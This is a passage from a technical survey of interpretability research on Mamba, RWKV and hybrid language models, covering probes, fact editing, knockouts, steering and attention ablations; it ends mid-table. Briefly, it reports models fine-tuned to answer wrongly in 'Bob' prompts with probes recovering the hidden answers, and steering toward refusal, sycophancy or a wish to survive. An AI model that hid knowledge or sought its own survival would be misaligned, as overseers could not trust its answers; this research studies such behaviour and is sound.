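To find where each model held the answer, the researchers used probes, small classifiers trained to predict something from a network's internal activity. They measured a probe's accuracy at every layer and token position, which gave a map for each model. High accuracy at one point means the answer can be read from the residual stream there, but it does not show that the model uses it.

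The placement of the attention determined whether a hybrid could recall at all. Scores on standard language benchmarks stayed about the same when either the placement or the ratio varied. In Transformers and in the hybrids that could recall, the answer appeared abruptly at a particular layer at the final position, where the model makes its prediction. The other hybrids showed no such jump.

The maps also showed that in Transformers, the recall signal disappeared from the intermediate positions, and the model retrieved the answer again at the end. A Transformer can drop the signal because its attention layers can still attend to the original pair. How closely hybrids followed this pattern depended on where their attention layers were.

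The researchers then traced the jump to a small number of attention heads, both in their own hybrids and in Olmo Hybrid, a released 7-billion-parameter model. They found some of these heads only by measuring how much each head added to the answer's logit.

### Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid, token by token

Olmo Hybrid can also be compared closely with Olmo 3, a Transformer of the same size. Both models were trained on 6 trillion tokens. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built the hybrid from repeated groups of three Gated DeltaNet layers and one softmax attention layer. The two models score similarly on Ai2's benchmarks. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports 55.1 in mathematics and 32.4 in coding for the hybrid, against 54.6 and 30.9 for Olmo 3.

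Averages like these can hide differences on particular kinds of token. In *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, Li and Merrill (2026) gave both models the same prose, Python, HTML and LaTeX, in sequences of 8,192 tokens, and compared the probability that each model assigned to every next token. The two models share a tokenizer and have closely matched training data and methods, so most of the difference should come from the architecture.

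The hybrid did better on most kinds of token, but by varying amounts. Its loss was 0.038 nats lower on content words, such as nouns and verbs, and 0.024 nats lower on function words, such as "the" and "of". A difference of 0.04 nats means the hybrid gave the correct token about 4% more probability, on average. Its advantage was still larger on content words after Li and Merrill adjusted for how common and difficult the tokens were.

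Li and Merrill measured the hybrid's advantage on tokens that completed a sequence already seen in the same text, from single repeated tokens up to sequences of 16. The advantage shrank as the repeated sequence got longer, and it was close to zero for long sequences. It was also smaller on closing brackets than on opening ones. A closing bracket depends on an earlier opening bracket, which attention can find directly.

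In constructed tests, Li and Merrill put 32 to 1,024 tokens of filler between a piece of information and the point where the model needed it. The Transformer was better at closing brackets and HTML tags at every distance. The hybrid was better at choosing between "he" and "she" for a person introduced earlier, and at naming which of two people had a given attribute.

The Transformer did not outperform the hybrid at naming the right person, which is a form of recall. This doesn't conflict with the capacity limits, because the model had to keep track of only two people, well within a recurrent state's capacity. The result also doesn't show that the hybrid's recurrent layers answered the question, because the hybrid has attention layers too, and Li and Merrill did not examine the models' internal components.

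They also compared three smaller models of about 1 billion parameters each: a Transformer, a 3:1 hybrid and a model with only Gated DeltaNet layers. Late in training, the Transformer and the purely recurrent model had similar average losses but did better on different kinds of tokens. On content words that did not repeat earlier text, the hybrid was best and the Transformer worst. On tokens that completed a repeated sequence of five, the recurrent model's loss was 0.10 to 0.20 nats higher than that of the other two, so it gave the correct token about 10% to 18% less probability.

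This deficit is much smaller than in Jelassi and colleagues' experiments, where Mamba often could not copy at all. The use of natural text probably explains much of the difference, because a model can often guess the end of a repeated phrase from its general knowledge of language, but can reproduce a random string only by remembering it. Li and Merrill's measure also scores one token at a time, given the correct earlier tokens, while Jelassi and colleagues counted a copied string as wrong if it contained a single error.

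## Factual recall, editing and steering in Mamba and RWKV

A language model stores facts in its weights, so a small recurrent state doesn't limit them. But to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in", the model has to combine "Eiffel" with "Tower", find the fact and carry it to the last token. Before Mamba appeared, researchers had methods for tracing these steps in Transformers, and in 2024 several groups tried them on Mamba and RWKV, which have no softmax attention.

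How well a method transfers from transformers to Mamba and RWKV depends mostly on which part of the model it acts on. Both have a residual stream, so methods that read or overwrite it need little change. Methods that read or delete attention weights need a substitute for those weights.

| Method | What researchers do | What it acts on | Change needed without attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant | Copy an activation from one run into another | Residual stream or a component's output | Little, but the components differ |
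| Steering vector | Add a direction that changes behaviour | Residual stream | None, and the state is a second place to add it |
| Logit and tuned lens | Turn a middle layer's vector into a prediction | Residual stream | None |
| Probe | Train a classifier on activations | Residual stream | None |
| Rank-one edit | Change one matrix to alter a fact | Weights, usually in an MLP | Mamba has no MLPs, so another matrix must serve |
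| Attention knockout | Stop one token from reading another | Attention weights | Redefine the weight or block the token's input |
| Function vector | Find heads that carry a task | Outputs of attention heads | Decide what counts as a head |

### RWKV's update

Bo Peng and colleagues introduced RWKV in 2023. Each of its layers has one block that moves information between tokens and another that works much like an MLP. In version 4, each channel of the first block computes

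$$o_t = \frac{\sum_{j<t} e^{-(t-1-j)w + k_j}\, v_j + e^{u+k_t}\, v_t}{\sum_{j<t} e^{-(t-1-j)w + k_j} + e^{u+k_t}}$$

The key $k_j$ and value $v_j$ are single numbers here, $w$ is the channel's learned decay rate, and $u$ is a learned adjustment for the current token. The layer stores only the two sums over earlier tokens, not the tokens themselves. At each step it multiplies both sums by $e^{-w}$ and adds the newest token's terms. It then multiplies the output by the receptance, a gate computed from the current token.

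Suppose old contributions halve at each step ($w \approx 0.69$), $u$ is 0 and every key is 0. Three successive tokens with values 1, 2 and 4 get weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so the output is 2.6. The third token can't change the 1:2 ratio between the first two weights, because the formula has no query.

RWKV computes its keys and values from a learned blend of the current token's vector and the previous one's. This blend can combine information from neighbouring tokens, as Mamba's short convolution does. RWKV version 5 replaces the vector of sums with a matrix split across several heads.

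### Where Mamba finds a fact

Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, compared Mamba-2.8b, which has 64 layers, with Pythia-2.8b, a Transformer of similar size. They used 400 facts such as "Michael Jordan professionally played", which the model should complete with "basketball". They ran the same sentence with Pelé as the subject, which changed the answer to "soccer", and then copied one vector at a time from the Jordan run into the Pelé run. They measured the share of the lost probability of "basketball" that each copy restored. If "basketball" had a probability of 0.8 in the Jordan run and 0.1 in the Pelé run, a copy that raised it to 0.45 would score 0.5.

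Transplanting the vector at the subject's last token ("Jordan") restored much of the answer in the early and middle layers, while transplanting the vector at the prompt's last token did so in the later layers. The switch came at about layer 46, and Sharma and colleagues describe it as sharper than in Pythia. Earlier work had found that the same two token positions mattered in GPT models.

The components inside the layers matched less well. In Transformers, MLP outputs matter at the subject and attention outputs at the end of the prompt. Mamba's state update resembled attention, since transplanting its output had a strong effect only at the end. But no component resembled an MLP by having a strong effect only at the subject. The output of the whole Mamba layer mattered at both places, so researchers can identify the token and depth where Mamba recalls a fact, but not the kind of component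 that holds it.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a linear map could replace the later layers. For each relation, such as "plays the sport", they used five examples to estimate a map from the subject's vector to the answer. The map gave the model's answer more than half the time for 10 of 26 relations in Mamba and 11 in Pythia. In both models it did badly on relations with many possible answers.

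### Editing a fact

Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, treats a weight matrix $W$ as a memory that returns a value for each key. To make a model say that Emmanuel Macron is the president of England, the method takes the vector $k_*$ that reaches the matrix at the subject's last token and searches for an output $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer. It then changes the matrix to

$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,u^\top}{u^\top k_*}$$

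so that $W' k_* = v_*$. The edit leaves any input perpendicular to $u$ unchanged, and ROME chooses $u$ to disturb typical inputs as little as possible. If $u$ is $k_*$ itself, scaled to length one, this is the delta rule at full write strength. DeltaNet makes such a correction to its state at every token, whereas ROME makes it once, to the weights.

In a Transformer, ROME edits a matrix in an MLP. Sharma and colleagues tried three matrices in Mamba instead: the one that feeds the convolution and state, the one that feeds the gate, and the one that writes the layer's result to the residual stream. They tested 2,000 edits at each layer and combined three scores:

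- whether the new answer became more probable than the old one;
- whether this also held for rewordings of the prompt;
- whether similar subjects kept their own answers.

Editing any of the three matrices gave high scores at a range of early and middle layers. The output matrix did best, while edits to the gate's matrix failed abruptly at some middle layers. Early-layer edits to the matrix that feeds the state carried over poorly to rewordings. For the gate and output matrices, performance fell after about layer 43, close to where transplants at the subject stopped working.

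This shows that rank-one editing works without MLPs. It is weaker evidence about where Mamba stores facts, because an edit can override a fact at a layer that never stored it. In Transformers, the best places to edit often differ from those that transplants identify. The first score is also lenient, because the new answer only has to rank above the old one, not be the model's top prediction.

### The indirect-object circuit

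*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) traces how Mamba names the recipient in sentences about three people. In one prompt, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to the office, Lauren and Isaac give away a necklace, and the model should name Lucas as the recipient. The paper studies a 48-layer model with 370 million parameters because it was the smallest Mamba that did the task well, with about 96% accuracy.

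Layers 0 and 39 stood out in both the transplant and zero-ablation experiments. To learn which layers move information between tokens, the researchers replaced every layer's convolution activations with those from a prompt with a different answer, which removed the information about the original names that each layer could pass to later tokens. They then restored the original activations one layer at a time, each time choosing the layer that improved accuracy most, until accuracy reached about 90%. Layer 39 was always restored first, and layer 15 was in every resulting set. Layer 0 appeared in only 18% of the sets, so it probably processes each name at its own token position.

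At layer 39, the convolution passes each name to the next token, where it enters the state. The induction circuit of Mamba-130M has the same one-token delay. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also noticed that the part of the convolution that should reach three tokens back is always zero in their model, probably because of a bug in Mamba's training code. The filter covers three tokens instead of four, which is still enough for the delay.

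Because they knew where a name enters the state, they could replace it. They averaged the state's input over many prompts for each name at each position in the sentence. Then they subtracted the average for the prompt's name from the input and added the average for another name. More than 95% of the time, the model preferred the answer that fitted the new name.

An average taken from the first name's position also worked at the second or third position, but averages from the first three positions worked much less well at the fourth and fifth, where names appear for the second time. The convolution at layer 39 doesn't reach far enough back to detect the repetition, so some earlier layer must mark a name as repeated.

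They also adapted edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much each connection between layers matters, and refined its result with a slower method that tests connections one by one. The final set of connections solved 88% of new prompts and included the convolution's shift. Circuit discovery thus worked on Mamba, but the resulting account doesn't explain how the earlier layers detect repeated names or how the later ones turn layer 39's output into an answer.

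### Steering vectors, lenses and probes

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tested three methods that act on the residual stream. For steering, they used pairs of multiple-choice answers, one showing a behaviour such as refusal, sycophancy or a wish to survive and the other its opposite. They computed a steering vector by subtracting the average activation for the second kind of answer from the average for the first, then multiplied it by a number between −3 and 3 and added it to the residual stream.

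The steering experiments compared Mamba with BTLM, a Transformer of about 3 billion parameters, and compared RWKV version 5 with Llama 2 at 7 billion parameters. The largest effect in Mamba changed the probability of a behaviour by 0.15, against 0.2 in BTLM. Steering for sycophancy and refusal did almost nothing in Mamba. RWKV responded to steering less than Llama 2, but more consistently across layers and multipliers. These are the best results over all layers, so they show what steering can achieve at the right layer.

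The logit lens converts the vector at a middle layer into token scores using the model's final output step. The tuned lens first adjusts that vector with a linear map trained for the layer. In Mamba and RWKV version 4, as in Transformers, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens did, and its predictions improved steadily with depth. In Mamba's earliest layers, the lenses mostly returned the input token. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to Mamba using the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into token scores.

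The third test was whether a probe can find the correct answer inside a model that outputs a wrong one. The researchers fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM on eleven tasks to answer correctly when a prompt contained "Alice" and wrongly when it contained "Bob". They trained probes on easy Alice questions and tested them on hard Bob questions. The best probe had an average score of 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on BTLM, where 1 means the probe always ranked true answers above false ones and 0.5 is chance.

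Both models scored near 0.5 on modular arithmetic and squaring. Mamba scored only 0.59 on modular arithmetic even in Alice prompts, so there was little correct knowledge for a probe to find. On most other tasks, the probes recovered answers that the models had learned not to give. Paulo and colleagues didn't run this test on RWKV.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, found a hazard in methods that delete parts of the residual stream. They examined Mamba, Mamba-2 and Mamba-3, a newer version whose state update uses complex numbers. In the Mamba-2 and Mamba-3 models they tested, one coordinate of the residual stream was typically more than 100 times as large as the median coordinate, and removing it across the middle layers eliminated all of the models' correct answers. The largest coordinate in the original Mamba was less dominant, and 22 of 27 correct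 answers survived its removal. An experimenter who deletes a direction that overlaps such a coordinate may break the whole model and mistake this for evidence about a particular concept.

### Cutting the link between two tokens

In a Transformer, attention knockout sets the attention weight between two tokens to zero over several consecutive layers. If the right answer becomes much less probable, information must have passed along that link. Sharma and colleagues looked for an equivalent in Mamba by subtracting one token's contribution from the state's output at a later token. This amounts to deleting an entry of the implicit attention matrix, but the model could often still use information from the earlier token.

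This is because the convolution spans four tokens, so the inputs to the state at the next three tokens also contain a trace of the deleted one. The activation function after the convolution mixes these traces, so they can't be subtracted exactly. Sharma and colleagues therefore blocked the token's route to all later tokens by replacing its input to the convolution with an average over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, in ten layers at a time.

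Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, returned to the finer cut. They define a knockout as setting one entry of the implicit attention matrix to zero:

$$a_{t,j} = 0$$

where $t$ is the reading token and $j$ the token it would otherwise read. Mamba-2's usual code never builds this matrix, so they rewrote the layer to do so. They cut links to the last token in windows of nine layers, on 672 factual prompts that all the compared models had answered correctly. Their models included several sizes of Mamba, Mamba-2 and GPT-2, as well as Falcon-Mamba, which has 7 billion parameters.

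| Link to the last token from | GPT-2 | Mamba | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject | Large drop about two-thirds of the way up | Similar drop | Similar drop |
| The relation ("is owned by") | Drop in early layers | Drop, then a rise, in late layers | Drop, then a rise, in late layers |
| The first token | Large drop | Little effect | Little effect |
| The last token itself | Little effect | Drop, then a steep rise, in late layers | Little effect |

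The subject result is the most reliable. Sharma and colleagues, using a coarser method, also found that information leaves the subject in layers 43 to 48 of Mamba-2.8b, about 70% of the way up the stack. This matches the depth where the finer cuts had the most effect. Llama 3 and Mistral depend on the subject at a similar depth.

The two methods seem to disagree about which layers matter for the relation. Sharma and colleagues halved the answer's probability by blocking the non-subject tokens in early and middle layers, while Endy and colleagues found a strong dependence on the relation only in late layers. But Sharma and colleagues' method stops a token from influencing anything after it, while Endy and colleagues' method stops only its direct influence on the last token. Mamba may pass information about the relation through intermediate tokens in early layers and use it at the last token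 in later ones.

The convolution further complicates the comparison. If Mamba writes a name into its state one token late, the end of "Beats Music" in "Beats Music is owned by" enters the state at "is", which counts as part of the relation. Cutting the relation tokens could then also remove information about the subject. The averaged results don't distinguish the two explanations because they pool all the relation tokens.

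The steep rise in Mamba is harder to explain. When Endy and colleagues cut the last token's link to itself in the final layers, the probability of the right answer rose to nearly 1 on almost every prompt, however low it had been before. They traced the effect to the last layer but didn't explain it. The cut can't have removed something the model needed for the answer, and it may have pushed the layer into a state that doesn't occur on ordinary text.

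Endy and colleagues show that cutting a single entry is feasible and can reveal which links matter, but Sharma and colleagues' objection still applies to null results, because information may still pass through the convolution after the cut. Zeroing an entry also doesn't undo the fading that the deleted token caused in earlier tokens.

Mamba also allows cutting features according to how fast they fade, which has no equivalent in softmax attention. Endy and colleagues sorted the features in each layer by fading speed. Cutting the slowest-fading third of the subject's features had nearly the same effect as cutting all of them, while cutting the fastest-fading third had almost no effect. This is expected if the cuts work as intended, because features that fade quickly can't carry a subject's name to the end of a sentence.

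### Function vectors beyond Transformers

To find function vectors in a Transformer, researchers average an attention head's output over prompts with correct examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, then insert that average into prompts whose examples have shuffled answers. If the right answer's score rises, the head's output encodes the task.

Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, repeated this with Mamba, Mamba-2 and two hybrids of 1.2 to 1.5 billion parameters, the sequential Zamba2 and the parallel Hymba. The method needs heads. Mamba-2 already splits its channels into heads, but the original Mamba has none, so they treated each of its layers as a single head.

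In both hybrids, the strongest function vectors came mainly from attention heads, even though Zamba2 has only 192 of these heads in six layers, compared with 2,368 heads in its 37 Mamba-2 layers. The researchers then added the vectors to prompts that contained no examples. On 17 tasks that draw on stored knowledge, the attention heads' vectors clearly improved both hybrids, while vectors from the recurrent half helped only slightly. On 16 tasks that depend on reading a passage, such as classifying its sentiment, the recurrent vectors made both hybrids worse.

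The original Mamba has function vectors by this test, and its middle layers matter most. Mamba-2 barely responded, but it could still learn from examples, since it picked up tasks whose labels the researchers had systematically swapped. Wang and colleagues suggest that it does so through some other mechanism, which they did not identify.

The comparison between architectures is rough because a "head" is a whole layer's output in Mamba but only a small part of one in Mamba-2, so the same percentage of heads covers very different amounts of the network. In Mamba, the top 2% of heads amounted to zero heads. Comparisons within a hybrid are more informative, though still uneven in Hymba, which has 25 attention heads and one Mamba head in every layer.

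### Reading and steering the state

In recurrent models, one can intervene on the state as well as the residual stream. Paulo and colleagues computed steering vectors from the states of Mamba and RWKV in the same way as from the residual stream. Adding the state vectors changed the models' behaviour, and combining them with residual-stream vectors worked slightly better than using either alone. The effects were not additive, probably because a vector added to the residual stream already changes the state at later layers.

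State steering needs only one addition because the state carries the change forward. In one example, the researchers subtracted RWKV's state for a prompt asking for English from its state for a prompt asking for French. They added half of this difference once, just before the model replied to "Tell me a story about dogs", and RWKV wrote the story in French.

Mohan and colleagues steered Mamba by multiplying activations in its recurrent block instead of adding a vector. They looked for a layer where information seemed to pass through few parameters (layer 20 in Mamba-130M), then amplified parts of its activations by factors of 2 and 5. They tuned these settings on general text and report an average gain of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks. For example, Mamba's score on a needle-in-a-haystack test rose from 84% to 92%.

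The researchers describe the targets as a small set of subspaces, but in Mamba they selected 668 of 768. Amplifying 87% of the subspaces is closer to amplifying the whole layer than to steering through a few directions. The seven models include a Mamba that the researchers had already steered and one that they had redesigned, so the result covers fewer than seven independent models.

The same paper claims that Mamba keeps facts in relatively few, overlapping subspaces. Removing the selected subspaces raised Mamba's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, on all nine kinds of fact tested. The headline increase of 394% is for one kind, the network that first broadcast a programme, and the others range from 46% to 475%. If the ablation covered all 668 subspaces, increases this large would show that the layer matters but not that it stores facts in a few subspaces.

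Wang and Reid read the state more directly, with the Jacobian lens, which other researchers had developed for Transformers earlier in 2026. The lens multiplies an activation by the average effect that small changes to it have on the last layer, measured over 1,000 texts, and converts the result into token scores. Wang and Reid fitted one lens to the residual stream and another to the recurrent state. They then checked whether each could find a concept that the model needed to reach an answer but didn't output, such as "Seattle" when asked which country borders the state where the Space Needle stands.

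In Mamba-2, the state lens did better than the residual lens on all six kinds of task. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.80 against 0.46 on arithmetic with several operations, and 0.71 against 0.30 on correcting typing errors. It also did better on five of the six in the original Mamba and on four or five in two versions of Mamba-3. In the Space Needle example, "Seattle" disappeared from the residual readout while Mamba-2 processed "its northern border", but it stayed at the top of the state readout. Studies that looked only at the residual stream, including the lens tests of 2024, therefore missed some of the information available to these models.

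Wang and Reid also fed the models lists of 80 words and counted how many earlier words the lenses could recover. The lenses recovered 6 to 8 words from the states of the Mamba models and 2 from the residual stream of Pythia-2.8b. This doesn't show that Mamba remembers more, because a Transformer keeps earlier words in its stored keys and values, which the lens didn't read.

Steering with the lens directions worked well for naming a word and badly for reasoning with it. Wang and Reid changed a concept in the residual stream and state together, for example from Canada to Brazil, and checked whether "Brazil" entered the five most probable next tokens. The method they borrowed from the Transformer work swaps the strengths of the two concepts, which can push the activation the wrong way. They replaced it with

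$$x' = x + |x \cdot a|\,(b - a)$$

where $x$ is the activation and $a$ and $b$ are the directions for the old and new concepts. The absolute value ensures that the edit always points towards the new concept. Success in Mamba-2 rose from 114 to 333 of 335 trials. The edits also differ in size, so the gain may come partly from pushing harder.

A second test required the model to use the changed concept. For example, if the hidden step in a question changes from Brazil to Mexico, the language in the answer should change from Portuguese to Spanish. The models often output the new concept itself, such as Mexico, instead. In Mamba-3, steering the state alone gave the requested answer in 16 of 90 trials, while steering the state and the residual stream together gave it in none. Paulo and colleagues had found only that the two kinds of steering added little to each other, whereas here combining them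 removed the effect.

Wang and Reid ran the same tests on Nemotron 3.5, an NVIDIA hybrid with Mamba-2 and attention layers. Their new steering method put the target word among the top five in all 621 trials. But their lenses covered only the residual stream and the Mamba-2 states, so they can't show what the attention layers retrieve from their stored keys and values.

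## Whether hybrids leave retrieval to their attention layers

If "Harry Potter" appears in a hybrid's context and "Harry" later appears again, either kind of layer could in principle retrieve "Potter". Jamba's developers suspected in 2024 that their model relied on its attention layers for this, and several groups have since tested the idea by removing parts of released hybrids.

### The heads that Jamba's developers inspected

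Lieber and colleagues trained a Transformer, a pure Mamba model and a hybrid of the two, each with 1.3 billion parameters, on 250 billion tokens per model. The Mamba model kept up with the Transformer on most benchmarks but did much worse on IMDB, where the task is to classify the sentiment of a film review, and on QuAC and NarrativeQA, where the task is to answer questions about a passage.

| Model | IMDB | QuAC | NarrativeQA |
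|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 84.1 | 27.9 | 45.8 |
| Mamba | 48.8 | 20.2 | 27.7 |
| Hybrid | 90.9 | 26.6 | 43.7 |

The IMDB prompts contained example reviews labeled "Positive" or "Negative", followed by a new review to label. The Mamba model often output "Very Good", "Funny" or "3/10" instead. Lieber and colleagues conjectured that a model without attention struggles with in-context learning, which earlier work had linked to induction heads. They accepted that Mamba can learn to copy when its training task requires it, but were unsure whether it also does so in ordinary training.

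To support the conjecture, they plotted the hybrid's attention patterns on a review that it classified correctly and the Mamba model did not. At the final colon, just before the answer, one head attended mostly to the labels of the earlier examples. They found 12 such heads in the hybrid, across all three of its attention layers.

Each earlier label also came right after a colon, so an induction head would attend to the same tokens as a head that looks for label words in general. The test with repeated random tokens could have distinguished them, but the developers didn't run it. They also didn't remove the heads to see whether the answers changed. They called the finding anecdotal, and it comes from a small research model, while the Jamba that AI21 released has 52 billion parameters.

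### Gather and Aggregate heads

Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, removed heads and traced retrieval to two kinds of head that work together. They started from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, where the model must answer with a letter. Suppose the options include "A. WPA" and "B. Access Point", each on its own line, and "Access Point" is right. The model needs to know the fact and find the letter before "Access Point" in the prompt.

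1. A Gather head works at the line break that ends each option. It attends to the tokens of that option and writes a summary of them into the residual stream, so that the vector at the second line break holds both "B" and "Access Point".
2. An Aggregate head, in a later layer, works at the last token of the prompt. It attends to the line breaks, gives most weight to the one that ends the right option, and raises the logit of "B".

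The Gather head binds a letter to an answer and the Aggregate head looks it up, much as a previous-token head and an induction head do for "Harry Potter". Unlike a previous-token head, which copies a single token, a Gather head can condense a segment of any length.

Bick and colleagues found the heads in Llama-3.1-8B, a Transformer with 32 layers, by removing layers from the end one at a time. Scores on tests of stored knowledge fell steadily, but the MMLU score barely moved until they removed one particular layer, and then it collapsed. They then kept the layers up to and including that one, with only one head in each of the last two. This reduced model scored 66% on MMLU but averaged only 39% on the knowledge tests, where the full model averaged 69%. Disabling either of the two heads cut the MMLU score to about 25%, the score of random guessing.

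The size of this drop depends on the pruning, which had already removed any other heads that might have helped. The same two heads mattered less in the full model. When asked for one value from a 20-entry dictionary in the prompt, the full model was right 85.6% of the time, compared with 76% without the Gather head and 62% without the Aggregate head. Bick and colleagues had to disable 20 heads to bring the full model's MMLU score down from 68% to 38%.

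The stripped model's high MMLU score also shows that a model can do well on that benchmark with little knowledge, as long as it can find the right letter. A low MMLU score after an ablation may therefore reflect a loss of retrieval.

### The same two steps in state-space models

Bick and colleagues looked for the pair in two models without softmax attention: Falcon-Mamba-7B, which uses the original Mamba layer, and Llamba-8B, a Mamba-2 model trained to imitate Llama-3.1-8B. In place of attention patterns, they used the implicit attention matrices of Mamba-2's heads and Mamba's channels. The table gives MMLU accuracy, in percent, after the same kind of pruning.

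| Model | Heads or channels kept in the last two layers | Both kinds present | Gather removed | Aggregate removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 Gather, 1 Aggregate | 66.3 | 24.4 | 25.6 | 25.6 |
| Llamba-8B | 1 Gather, 2 Aggregate | 58.9 | 42.2 | 38.0 | 29.8 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 4 Gather, 4 Aggregate | 52.3 | 35.9 | 39.4 | 25.0 |

Eight of Falcon-Mamba's thousands of channels were enough for it to reach 52%. But removing one kind of head left both recurrent models well above chance, so other parts of the models also contributed.

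The researchers then restricted the surviving heads so that Gather heads could attend only within one answer option, and Aggregate heads only to the line breaks. They report that the restricted models scored as well as the unrestricted ones, which is good evidence that the heads work as described. As with knockouts, though, the restriction doesn't undo the fading that the excluded tokens caused.

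The maps from the Mamba models were blurrier than Llama's. Gather heads also picked up tokens from outside their own option, and Aggregate heads spread weight to the neighbours of the line breaks. Bick and colleagues attribute this to the state, which cannot change sharply from one token to the next. They argue that recurrent models compensate by dividing the work among many weaker heads. When they disabled the 30 heads that mattered most for the dictionary task, Llamba-8B's MMLU score fell only from 60.7% to 58.1%, while Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 68.1% to 38.7%. The smaller Llamba-3B, however, lost ten points after they disabled the first ten heads.

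### Aggregation in Zamba2

Zyphra's Zamba2-7B has an attention layer after about every six Mamba-2 layers. Bick and colleagues chose nine attention heads, in two of its layers, that seemed important for MMLU. (They give the number as six in the introduction to that section.) They zeroed only the last row of each head's attention pattern, so the heads could no longer move information to the last token but could still move it between earlier tokens.

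Intervening on attention heads lowered MMLU accuracy from 64.3% to 34.9%, but scores on the knowledge tests stayed at about 70%, so the intervention can't have broken the model in general. The model needs these heads at the last token to find the letter of the right answer. Bick and colleagues conclude that hybrids rely on their attention layers for aggregation.

The experiment did not disable any Mamba-2 heads in Zamba2, so it doesn't show how much the recurrent layers contribute to aggregation. The remaining 34.9% is ten points above guessing, and the recurrent layers may account for some of that. The experiment also didn't identify which layers do the gathering.

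A second experiment instead put attention into a recurrent model. Bick and colleagues built a version of Llamba-8B by training each Mamba-2 layer separately to imitate the corresponding layer of Llama-3.1-8B. It scored 64% on the knowledge tests, close to Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, against 67%. They then replaced one Mamba-2 layer at a time with the original attention layer. Most replacements left the MMLU score unchanged or lowered it, but replacing layer 17, which contains Llama's Aggregate heads, raised it to 50%. Swapping in just one head from that layer raised it to 44%, and two heads accounted for the full gain.

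This shows that the missing ability was in a very small part of the network. It is weaker evidence that a Mamba-2 layer cannot aggregate, because the released Llamba-8B, whose layers were trained together, scores 60.7% without attention.

### Whether Transformers and state-space models share a mechanism

Bick and colleagues say their result contradicts Arora and colleagues' study of small models, in which the Transformers used induction across two layers and Mamba and DeltaNet retrieved the answer directly in one. Bick and colleagues attribute the conflict to differences in setup. Arora and colleagues trained models of a few layers on artificial tasks, while Bick and colleagues examined large pretrained models on ordinary benchmarks.

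This can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found one-layer induction in Mamba-130M, a pretrained model. The task probably matters more. In the "A B … A" prompts and in associative recall, each key was right next to its value, so Mamba's short convolution could bind them. An MMLU option is often longer than the four tokens the convolution covers. Binding them then needs a different component, and an earlier layer's state is the obvious candidate. Arora and colleagues saw this in their tree task, though only in Mamba models without a convolution.

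The two groups also describe the computation at different levels. "Gather, then aggregate" and "bind, then look up" both describe the steps of an algorithm, and Arora and colleagues also found both steps when they looked inside the Mamba layer. The architectures share these steps but differ in which component does each one, how many layers it takes, and how sharply a component can select a single token. Bick and colleagues' own measurements of blurred maps and redundant heads show such differences.

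### Removing attention from RecurrentGemma and Jamba

If hybrids rely on attention for retrieval, they should fail at it when attention is turned off. Zani, Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Contextual Sparsity as a Tool for Mechanistic Understanding of Retrieval*, tested this on RecurrentGemma-2B, a small hybrid from Google whose attention reaches back only 2,048 tokens. The model never found a sentence hidden in a long text when all attention heads were off, but it did nearly as well as the intact model with 2 of its 10 heads per layer on.

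Michalak and Abreu (2025) extended the test to RecurrentGemma-9B and Jamba-Mini-1.6 in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*. They hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in essays of up to 4,096 tokens, then asked each model for the best thing to do in San Francisco. They tested ten essay lengths and placed the sentence at ten depths. They ranked attention heads by the entropy of their attention weights, which is low when a head concentrates on a few tokens. In each run they kept the heads with the lowest entropy and set the outputs of the others to zero.

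All three models scored 0% with no attention heads. Jamba scored 100% with 27 or more of its 32 heads per layer, and its score declined gradually with fewer. Michalak and Abreu say that 5 heads, or about 15%, are the fewest that give near-perfect retrieval, but elsewhere in the paper they place the sudden drop to zero at 6 heads. Repeating the context and the question in the prompt, a method meant to help recurrent models recall, didn't restore any retrieval.

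They conclude that retrieval depends only on attention, not on the recurrent layers. To check general ability, they ran Jamba on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and on MMLU. Without attention, the GLUE score dropped by 6.6 points and the MMLU score by about 42. With 5 heads per layer, MMLU dropped by only 6. Based on Bick and colleagues' analysis, MMLU probably dropped more than GLUE without attention because it requires the model to retrieve a letter from the prompt, which most GLUE tasks do not.

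One of their other results fits the conclusion less well. When they set all of RecurrentGemma-2B's attention weights to zero while it read the prompt and restored them while it wrote the answer, the score rose from 50.3% to 68.8%. When they instead hid only the needle from attention while the model wrote the answer, the score fell to 3.7%. So the model needs attention to look up the needle, but not to prepare it for the lookup. With attention off during reading, the needle's keys and values came from a residual stream that only the recurrent layers and MLPs had contributed to. The recurrent layers therefore supplied at least some of what attention later searched.

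### Removing either component from smaller hybrids

Neither of those studies removed the recurrent layers. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, removed each component in turn from two models with fewer than a billion parameters. Qwen3.5-0.8B is a sequential hybrid with 18 Gated DeltaNet layers and 6 attention layers. Falcon-H1-0.5B is a parallel hybrid whose 36 blocks each contain a Mamba-2 path and an attention path. The last column gives perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better).

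| Model | What they removed | MMLU | HellaSwag (common sense) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Nothing | 48.9% | 51.6% | 7.6 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Gated DeltaNet layers | 25.0% | 26.8% | 268,337 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Attention layers | 21.4% | 34.1% | 625 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | Nothing | 56.8% | 51.2% | 5.6 |
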